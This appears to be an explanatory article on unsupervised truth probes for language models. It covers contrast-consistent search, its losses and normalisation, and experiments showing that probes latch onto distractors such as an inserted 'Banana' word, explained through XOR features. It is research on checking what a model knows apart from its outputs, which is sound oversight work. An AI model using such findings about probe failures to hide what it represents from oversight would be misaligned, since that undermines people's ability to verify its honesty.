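# When unsupervised truth probes find a character's opinion or a distracting feature instead

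## How a probe is trained without labels

Unsupervised truth probes are small classifiers that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to read off whether the model treats a statement as true. "Unsupervised" means that nobody tells the classifier which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), as a way to get answers from a model without relying on its output. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reported that CCS and similar methods often pick up something else that stands out in the activations, such as an arbitrary word at the end of the prompt or the stated opinion of a character called Alice. Researchers have since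 repeated the test on newer models, proposed repairs and argued over how much the failures matter. The experiments all build on the same procedure, and most of the disputes are about what a particular step of it does.

### Activations, probes and the case for doing without labels

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. The list has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, and 1,024 in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model common in this research. Probing studies usually keep only the last token's activations at one chosen layer, because in models like GPT-J only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text.

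A linear probe turns such a list into a single probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}(x)$ is the activation for the text $x$ (after a normalising step described below), $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, so a linear probe can work only if the model represents the feature along a single direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) states this assumption explicitly.

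Fitting this sort of probe is easy with labelled examples. *DePass* (2025) trained one classifier per layer on last-token activations from true and false prompts. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers of the Llama and Qwen models it used.

The labels come from people, though, and Burns and colleagues had in mind the cases where people's judgement is the weak link. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and if human raters reward answers that look right, the model may go on producing errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues blame the training objective for this, not a lack of capability, so they do not expect larger models to cure it. A probe fitted to human labels may have the same defect, since it could learn to predict what a human would say. Farquhar and colleagues add a conceptual difficulty: there is no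 well-defined procedure for labelling what a *model* knows, as opposed to what the labeller knows or thinks the model knows. (They use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in the model's weights, and leave aside the debate over whether language models believe anything.)

### From one question to a pair of activations

CCS begins by answering a question both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", this gives the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes", written $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", written $x^-$. One is true and the other false, but writing the pair doesn't require knowing which. Any question with two mutually exclusive answers works, so for film reviews the two copies may end in "positive" and "negative".

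The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the last token's activations, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, at one layer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, while Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which uses essentially the same procedure, uses the layer where CCS performs best on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

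Two things now separate the halves of the pair: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, and the first is likely to be much the larger. Normalisation is the step meant to remove it. For a whole set of questions, the researcher computes the average activation of the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and separately the average activation of the "No" texts, $\mu^-$, and subtracts each from its own group:

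$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Most versions also rescale each group. Burns and colleagues divide by a measure of the activations' average size, though they consider rescaling inessential. Farquhar and colleagues divide by the standard deviation.

For example, suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers, and the set contains two questions, the one about cats and "Is 22+59=237?", whose answer is "No".

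| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |

The "Yes" average is (5, 1) and the "No" average is (1, 0). Before the subtraction, the first number depends only on the appended word, and the second depends on both the word and whether the text is true. Afterwards, the first number is zero everywhere, and the second is 2 for each true text and −2 for each false one.

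### The two losses and the averaged prediction

Training a probe means adjusting $\theta$ and $b$ to make some penalty, the loss, as small as possible. Ordinary supervised training penalises disagreement with the labels. CCS has none, so Burns and colleagues built the penalty from two properties that the probabilities of a statement and its negation ought to have. The first is that they add up to one, which gives the consistency loss:

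$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this perfectly by putting out 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss rules that out by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

This term is no use alone either, since a probe that puts out 0 for every text brings it down to nothing. CCS minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all the contrast pairs. Because consistency is only a penalty and not a strict rule, $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ may differ after training, although both should estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". The final prediction is therefore their average:

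$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

with anything over 0.5 counting as "Yes".

In the two-question example, a probe with weights (0, 1) and constant 0 assigns $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ to the true texts and $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ to the false ones. On the question about cats, the consistency loss is zero, the confidence loss is $0.12^2 \approx 0.014$, and the averaged prediction is 0.88, so the probe answers "Yes". On the sum, the averaged prediction is 0.12, so it answers "No". Larger weights would bring the loss closer to zero. Real activations separate true from false texts less cleanly, and the next table gives the loss for other pairs of outputs.

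| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The third and fourth rows show a quirk. Both pairs miss consistency by the same margin and lead to the same prediction, yet the loss for the first is more than twice as high, because the confidence term checks only for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. The last row is another symptom: a probe restricted to one constant output does best at 0.4, not at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this downward pull, and they replaced the confidence loss with a symmetric version, which all their experiments use. It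 takes whichever of the two outputs lies closest to either end of the range, 0 or 1, and squares its distance $d$ from that end:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = d^2, \qquad d = \min_{x \,\in\, \{x_i^+,\, x_i^-\}} \; \min\left\{p(x),\, 1-p(x)\right\}$$

Under this version the third and fourth rows both total 0.05.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss over 1,000 passes through the data. Different random starts, or seeds, can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues ran ten seeds and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which needs no labels. Farquhar and colleagues ran fifty and reported them all to show how reliable the method was. This difference matters when interpreting their results, because the probe from one seed may track the correct answer while the probe from another tracks a distractor.

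A low loss in training also does not guarantee consistent probabilities on new questions. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, re-ran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J and found that the loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, worse than answering 0.4 every time. The probes had overfitted, and they often classified "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the averaged prediction is often right even when one of its two parts is badly wrong. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) treats the output as the model's own estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and Roger's results are some reason for caution about that interpretation.

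### Which side is "true", and where labels come back in

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite predictions. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ flips a whole probe's predictions in the same way, turning every output $p$ into $1-p$. This never changes the symmetric loss, and it doesn't change the original loss for any pair whose outputs add up to one. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is the true one.

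Burns and colleagues used labels to choose between a probe's two readings, scoring each probe both ways on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues do much the same and call the step "truth-disambiguation". It uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that no probe can score below 50%. Roger measured the effect by scoring untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. In a reply to Roger's post, Burns took this as further evidence that accurate directions stand out in the activations, doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, and pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error fivefold. Neither disputes that 50% is too low a baseline in those settings.

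In principle, the sign can be determined without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Are cats mammals? Yes" in one group and "Is 22+59=237? Yes" in the other. If the groups really are the true and the false statements, the conjunction of these two must be false, so whichever group the probe assigns it to is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix, on the condition that the model can evaluate conjunctions. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, report using conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method has not become standard practice, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* still lists the sign as something unsupervised methods need to determine separately.

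Labels enter at a second, less obvious point. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half of the questions had one answer and half the other, which they could do only because they had the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post by researchers who had set out to replicate the 2022 results, explains why normalisation depends on this balance. If the false sum in the two-question example is replaced with "Is 22+59=81?", "Yes" is correct both times. Both "Yes" texts then have the activation (5, 3), and both "No" texts have (1, −2). Each group's average equals its activations, so subtracting the averages leaves only zeros. Normalisation removes the information about truth along with the appended word, because the two always coincide in this set.

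CCS is fairly tolerant of imbalance between the two possible answers. The replicators found that it degraded considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, and 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. But the post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic. The answer should be "No" almost every time, a far greater imbalance than anything in the 2022 tests.

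### Simpler methods on the same pairs

Once the pairs are normalised, much simpler methods can be used. Burns and colleagues subtract one half of each pair from the other, $\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They then split the questions into two groups according to which side of zero they fall on along that direction. This is called the top-component method, or CRC-TPC. In the two-question example, the differences are (0, 4) and (0, −4), so the top component is the second number, which represents truth.

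PCA has no consistency term, and yet it ends up looking for something very similar. Write $u$ and $v$ for the positions of the "Yes" half and the "No" half along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = \mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last adds to the variance when the halves fall on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. So it is not surprising that the top-component method does nearly as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that its special loss may not be very important.

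PCA relies on variance, which depends on scale. This is a drawback because the scale of a direction can change without affecting the network's behaviour if later layers compensate. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried a "bimodal salience search", which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps on either side of zero, however far apart the clumps are. Farquhar and colleagues instead used k-means, which assigns each difference to the nearer of two cluster centres. Like CCS, none of these methods determines the sign.

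Judging an unsupervised method requires a floor and a ceiling for its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues follow Roger in using an untrained random probe as the floor. Their ceiling is logistic regression, a supervised linear classifier, trained on both halves of each pair with the correct answers as labels. They report its accuracy on its own training data, which makes the ceiling slightly too high. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), which adapts CCS from yes-no questions to rankings, also treats supervised probing as an upper bound. The ceiling is mainly useful for checking whether the activations contain the answer, because if logistic regression succeeds where the unsupervised methods fail, the answer was there and the methods failed to find it.

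### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Each dataset supplied 1,000 examples, except one that had 500, with 60% for training and 40% for testing, in about nine prompt wordings. They mainly compared the probe with zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model rates more probable. The calibrated version of zero-shot prompting shifts the threshold until the predictions split evenly between the two answers, a correction that also suits balanced data.

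| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top-component method | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

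CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, four points above calibrated zero-shot at 67.2%. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets; on T0, CCS scored 77.6% and calibrated zero-shot 90.5%. T5 accounts for well over half of the four-point lead, and CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot on RoBERTa. Logistic regression scored 12.5 points higher than CCS on average, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS did not recover.

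Readers were impressed that a method with almost no access to the answers did well at all, and beating the model's own answers was not the main aim. Burns and colleagues also had evidence that the method was finding something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when they transferred it to other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. A single contrast pair was sometimes enough to find a good direction, though results varied widely between datasets. They also reported that CCS varied less than zero-shot between prompt wordings and stayed accurate under a misleading prefix. They suggested that models may represent truth in a way that is independent of the task and stands out enough for simple methods to find, provided the model can evaluate the statement and is actually doing so while it processes the text.

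The argument for expecting the probe to find truth rests on negation. Burns and colleagues held that truth satisfies consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a probe with a low loss would probably be a truth probe. But *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* points out that any yes-or-no variable can be expected to add up to one across a statement and its denial, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss.

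CCS therefore relies more on normalisation than on the loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), it assumes that the appended "Yes" or "No" is the most salient difference between the halves of a pair, and that once normalisation has removed this difference, the next most salient is the truth. The procedure doesn't check whether this assumption holds for a given set of prompts.

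## An arbitrary word at the end of the prompt

In December 2023 Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in which they added a random word, unrelated to the question, to the end of prompts to give CCS a more prominent feature than truth to find.

### Film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed"

The team started from the IMDb film reviews, which the probe has to sort into positive and negative. Each prompt contains a review and a sentence about its sentiment, which ends in "positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. They split the questions at random into two equal groups, then added ". Banana" to the end of every prompt in the first group and ". Shed" to the end of every prompt in the second. Both halves of a pair received the same word, so a pair might end in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana".

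Because the assignment was random, the word carries no information about the review, and a probe that predicts the word perfectly will match the correct answer about half the time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored every probe against both the review's sentiment (ground-truth accuracy) and the inserted word (distractor accuracy). They used Chinchilla-70B at layer 30 and ran each method with 50 seeds. As usual, they recorded activations at the last token, which now belonged to the inserted word instead of the answer.

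On the ordinary prompts, all the unsupervised methods had high ground-truth accuracy, in line with the 2022 results. On the modified prompts, their ground-truth accuracy was 50%. PCA and k-means predicted the word instead. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights gave different results. A substantial number predicted the word with 100% accuracy, while the rest did not predict the sentiment and did not reliably predict the word.

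The activations still contained information about sentiment. Logistic regression, the supervised upper bound, worked well in all of the team's experiments. When the team plotted the activations along their first three principal components, the reviews split clearly into two groups by word and more faintly by sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the test to try a different normalisation, and also found that with the ordinary normalisation the first component separated "banana" from "shed".

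Farquhar and colleagues admit that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature. The experiment is useful because "Banana" is clearly not a kind of knowledge, so a probe that detects it can't have found a subtler version of the truth. Real data could still contain a less obvious pattern of this sort, for instance if some questions began with "What" and the others with "Why".

### Other datasets and models

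The result held up unevenly on other datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, the results with Chinchilla were roughly the same, though the methods weren't very accurate there even on the ordinary prompts. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a text, PCA and k-means still did well on the correct answer even with the inserted words. In the plots, the largest component of variation separated the questions by which choice was correct, and the inserted word came second. CCS again varied from seed to seed, sometimes finding the answer and sometimes the word.

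T5-11B, one of the models from the 2022 tests, gave results similar to Chinchilla's on IMDb and BoolQ, but with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, unlike on IMDb, every unsupervised method was near chance even without a distractor, although logistic regression could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that T5-11B encoded the answer along some direction, but not prominently enough for an unsupervised method to find it.

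T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B with additional training to follow instructions, was more resistant to the inserted words. The team thinks the extra training may have made the answer stand out more. That is plausible because the two models otherwise share a design and size, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and with some random seeds CCS still found the inserted word instead of the answer.

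So the probe doesn't always find the inserted word instead of the correct answer. The result depends on how strongly the model represents the correct answer compared with the inserted word. This differs between models and tasks, and nobody using the method without labels can check it.

### All fifty seeds or the best of ten

The split between seeds complicates comparison with the 2022 figures, for which Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss probe out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues plotted all fifty of theirs, which shows how often training ends at each solution. The 2022 procedure therefore may not return a probe for "Banana", even if many seeds track it.

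The effect of choosing the lowest-loss seed depends on the dataset. On IMDb, it could not have helped CCS, because ground-truth accuracy was at chance for the modified prompts. On DBpedia, some seeds found the right answer. If those seeds had the lowest loss, the 2022 procedure would have hidden the problem, and if the word probes did, it would have picked one of them and failed. The plots show accuracy but not loss, so it is unclear which would have happened. Loss may favour the word, since a word that divides the prompts cleanly in two probably lets a probe push its outputs closer to 0 and 1 than a review's sentiment does, but this is a guess.

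PCA and k-means give results that barely change with the seed. They also provide the clearest evidence from IMDb, where both tracked the arbitrary word.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved in two theorems that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can do as well on the CCS loss as a truth probe, which led to the experiment.

Theorem 1 applies to any rule $h$ that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as the correct answer, the presence of "Banana", or a separate coin toss for each question. Each rule defines a probe that outputs $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" half of the pair and $1-h(q_i)$ for the "No" half. By the theorem, this probe has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction is exactly $h(q_i)$.

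The proof is short. Putting the probe's outputs into the consistency loss gives

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = \left[h(q_i) - h(q_i)\right]^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is also zero, because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two outputs must be 0:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\left\{h(q_i),\, 1-h(q_i)\right\}^2 = 0$$

Neither loss can be negative, so zero is the minimum. The averaged prediction is the mean of the "Yes" output and one minus the "No" output. Both terms equal $h(q_i)$, so their mean does too.

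Ten questions allow 1,024 rules of this kind, and each has a probe with zero loss. Only two of these rules are useful, the one that gives the correct answers and its exact reverse.

Theorem 2 extends the point to probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1, as real ones do. It uses the XOR operation, written $\oplus$. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is on when exactly one of them is on, and Farquhar and colleagues extend it to probabilities as $a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$. This means that $p \oplus 0 = p$ and $p \oplus 1 = 1-p$. Take any probe $p$, let $f_p$ be the yes-or-no classification that results from its averaged predictions, and let $g$ be any rule at all. The theorem states that the transformed probe

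$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right]$$

has exactly the same loss as $p$ and classifies every question according to $g$ (leaving aside exact ties at 0.5). The term in square brackets is 1 only for the questions on which $p$ and $g$ disagree, so the transformation leaves the other questions alone and turns both outputs around on these.

For example, suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" half of a pair and 0.3 for the "No" half. Its averaged prediction is 0.8, so it answers "Yes". If the rule $g$ requires "No", the outputs become 0.1 and 0.7, and the averaged prediction is 0.2. In both cases, the consistency loss is 0.04 and the symmetric confidence loss is 0.01. The theorem needs the symmetric version because the original confidence loss would penalise the first pair of outputs more than the second.

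### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues note that this doesn't mean a linear probe can compute one or that training would find one.

A linear probe can often match nearly any rule on its training questions, even one that assigns answers by coin toss. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 pairs (1,200 texts) from most datasets, and GPT-J's activations contain 4,096 numbers. If there are more dimensions than texts, and no text's activation is a linear combination of the others, a linear probe can push each text's output up or down almost at will. (Normalisation excludes the rules that give every question the same answer.) But a probe that had memorised coin tosses would fail on new questions, because a probe can carry a rule over to new questions only if the model's activations encode that rule systematically.

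The rule that training finds then depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a training procedure favour one solution over another that fits equally well. These biases could come from the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the model. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth. A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and still hold that training usually finds truth, but that is an empirical claim about models and does not follow from the loss.

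### How a probe can report a word that both halves share

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had studied how models represent true and false statements, commented on the team's online announcement of the paper that the "Banana" result looked impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both halves the same output. On a "Banana" question it outputs 1 and 1, and the consistency loss is $[1-(1-1)]^2 = 1$. On a "Shed" question it outputs 0 and 0, and the consistency loss is again 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a total loss of only 0.25. CCS should therefore avoid a "Banana" detector, but some seeds seemed to have found one.

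Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had instead learned the XOR of two features, whether the text ends in "Banana" and whether it has the negative label.

| Text ends in | "Banana"? | Negative label? | Probe's output (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a "Banana" question, then, $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$:

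$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[1-(1-0)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{1,0\}^2 = 0, \qquad \tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(1-0)\right] = 1$$

On a "Shed" question, $p(x^+) = 0$ and $p(x^-) = 1$:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[0-(1-1)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{0,1\}^2 = 0, \qquad \tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0+(1-1)\right] = 0$$

The loss is zero throughout, and the averaged prediction is 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question. Averaging reveals the word because it reverses the output for the negative half of each pair, which cancels the label's part in the XOR. The probe's output on a single text isn't enough to identify it. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with "ends in Banana" as the rule $h$.

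The converse also holds. If a probe has zero loss on a pair, its two outputs add up to one and at least one of them is 0 or 1, so one is 1 and the other is 0. Every zero-loss probe therefore computes some yes-or-no property of the question, XORed with the label. That includes the probe CCS is meant to find, which detects whether a text is true. For example, a text that labels a review as positive or negative is true if either the review is positive or the label is negative, but not both, so its truth is the XOR of those two properties.

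| Probe's output on a text | What the averaged prediction reports |
|---|---|
| Sentiment XOR negative label | The review's sentiment |
| "Banana" XOR negative label | The inserted word |
| Sentiment XOR "Banana" XOR negative label | Sentiment XOR "Banana" |

The third probe caused some confusion in the discussion. Another commenter proposed that CCS had learned the XOR of "Banana" with the text's *truth* rather than its label. Marks at first thought this was possible, but then noticed that it gives the wrong prediction. A probe for the XOR with truth also has zero loss, but its output agrees with the sentiment half the time and with the word half the time. A CCS seed that learned it would score 50% on both measures, the same as a seed that had learned nothing.

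### Why normalisation leaves the feature in place

Normalisation is meant to remove the label, but it doesn't remove everything built from the label. For example, suppose a model represents each text with three numbers, one for the label, one for the inserted word and one for the XOR of the two.

| Text ends in | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (4, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
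| negative. Banana | (0, 1, −2) | (0, 1, −2) |
| positive. Shed | (4, −1, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |
| negative. Shed | (0, −1, 2) | (0, −1, 2) |

The positive-label texts average (4, 0, 0) and the negative-label texts average (0, 0, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its texts sets the first number to zero but leaves the third, the XOR, unchanged. The XOR is 2 in half of each group's texts and −2 in the other half, so it averages zero. Shah's explanation was that normalisation removes the label information that a linear probe can read, while the model encodes the XOR in a nearly separate direction.

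The intended feature survives normalisation for the same reason. Balanced answers leave the sentiment feature with no average effect for normalisation to subtract, and the random half-and-half split does the same for the word. Shah concluded that it is unclear how any further normalisation could remove the unwanted XOR without also breaking the intended use of CCS.

The example also explains the results for PCA and k-means, which work on the difference between the halves of each pair. This difference is (0, 0, 4) for "Banana" questions and (0, 0, −4) for "Shed" questions. The second number, which represents the word on its own, is the same in both halves and cancels. As long as normalisation rescales both halves alike, the differences can depend on the word only if the model represents the label differently depending on which word follows it. PCA and k-means tracked the word on IMDb, which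 suggests that Chinchilla's activations contained an interaction of this kind.

Shah also had direct evidence from PCA plots that the team had left out of the paper, though he couldn't remember whether they showed this distractor or one of the many others the team had tried. As a reason for a model to represent the XOR, he pointed out that if two features and their XOR have separate directions, a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a linear operation. An XOR direction might be especially useful when a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, because the truth of the answer is itself an XOR. He guessed that the pattern would recur in other settings but called this speculation.

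### Marks's experiments

Marks found the general version of this idea hard to believe. Suppose someone trains a supervised probe to detect a feature $a$ on data in which another feature $b$ is always off, so that $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical. If the model represents both equally strongly, the probe will rely on both. On data in which $b$ is on, $a \oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$, so it cancels out the contribution of $a$ and accuracy drops to 50%. The same would happen with every feature that was constant during training, but in practice probes often work on somewhat different data.

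Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right. He took about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and a similar number of negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the others. Then he recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations on the final full stop, trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

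The interesting feature was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not". A model has no evident reason to compute it, since it corresponds to nothing in the meaning of the text. Linear probes still classified it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as they did the XORs of the other features he tried. In a variation close to the original experiment, he appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text, and a linear probe could also classify the XOR of those two choices.

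In another test, Marks repeated the step that CCS relies on, subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from each of them and doing the same for the statements without "not". A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" and "Alice" and the XOR of "not" and truth. Shah's explanation of the "Banana" result predicts this, and Marks found it in a different model with different features.

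Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could classify it accurately. He would normally also have required that the model use the feature, which his experiments don't show. One commenter had more trouble finding XORs. They tried an internal model on Amazon product reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front, and reported, with low confidence, over 90% accuracy for the name and the sentiment separately but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR direction, because a probe that detects whether either feature is present gets three of the four combinations right.

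### Why the XORs are there, and why probes usually ignore them

No linear probe can compute the XOR of two features from those features alone, because no straight line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the probe doesn't need a dedicated XOR direction if the model happens to compute some other combination. For example, if the activations also contain a direction for "both $a$ and $b$", then

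$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

and the right-hand side is a weighted sum. As a commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* remarked, any combination that isn't itself a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ will do.

Marks thought the most likely explanation was a diffuse version of this, in which a model computes many features that each correlate slightly with "both $a$ and $b$" and a probe adds them up. He wasn't satisfied with it, because adding up faint signals should give a noisy result and his probes were almost perfect. Another suggestion was interference. If a model uses some of the same components to compute both features, the presence of one may slightly change how the model writes the other, and a probe could detect this systematic shift.

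He tested whether XORs are readable in any large network, whatever it has learned. He shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which preserves many of their statistical properties but destroys what the model has learned. Linear probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but they didn't beat the 75% baseline on their XOR. Fabien Roger, who had re-examined CCS earlier in 2023, got a compatible result by passing artificial inputs through small random networks. XORs became readable there only when the inputs contained many redundant copies of each feature. One commenter objected that the shuffled network is a poor control for the idea that training produces representations useful for many tasks, because nobody would expect a random network to have them. If that idea is right, XORs should be harder to read in earlier layers, which could be checked.

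There must also be a limit to how many XORs a model can represent. With $n$ features there are about $2^n$ possible XORs of two or more features, and Marks worried that models might contain exponentially more features than anyone had thought. A commenter used a theorem about matrices to show that a linear probe can read all of these XORs only if the activations have at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for even 25 features. Shah expected XORs of two features to be common, but not XORs of many.

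It is then unclear why ordinary probes generalise at all. Shah's answer was that the plain features stand out more than their XORs, so a probe relies mostly on the plain features. Marks's data fit this explanation. When he ran PCA on the activations, "not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. His truth probes also generalised well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, though less well from unnegated statements to negated ones.

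*Compressed Computation* (2025) derives a similar preference in a toy network that computes "both $a$ and $b$" for pairs of inputs. A linear probe can read both the plain feature and the XOR from the network's neurons, but the XOR takes larger weights. In the paper's worked case, the weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the plain feature. Most training procedures penalise large weights, so a supervised probe will tend to learn the plain feature.

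CCS doesn't benefit from this preference. Normalisation removes the plain label feature and the consistency loss penalises the plain word feature, so only properties XORed with the label remain. Farquhar and colleagues also trained their probes without a penalty on large weights. Shah expected that without normalisation, CCS would find the plain label in nearly all of their experiments. Normalisation therefore makes it possible for CCS to find either truth or "Banana".

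### Later evidence on XOR features

More recent work has looked mainly at one XOR, that of truth and negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) finds two directions that separate true statements from false ones. The first works the same way whether or not a statement contains a negation. The second swaps the true and false sides for negated statements, which makes it an XOR of truth and negation. But the second direction isn't always present. True and false statements built on "larger than" and "smaller than" separated only along the first, and the paper concludes that models don't always classify a statement as affirmative or negated. This is some evidence against the strong claim that a model represents the XOR of *any* two features it represents.

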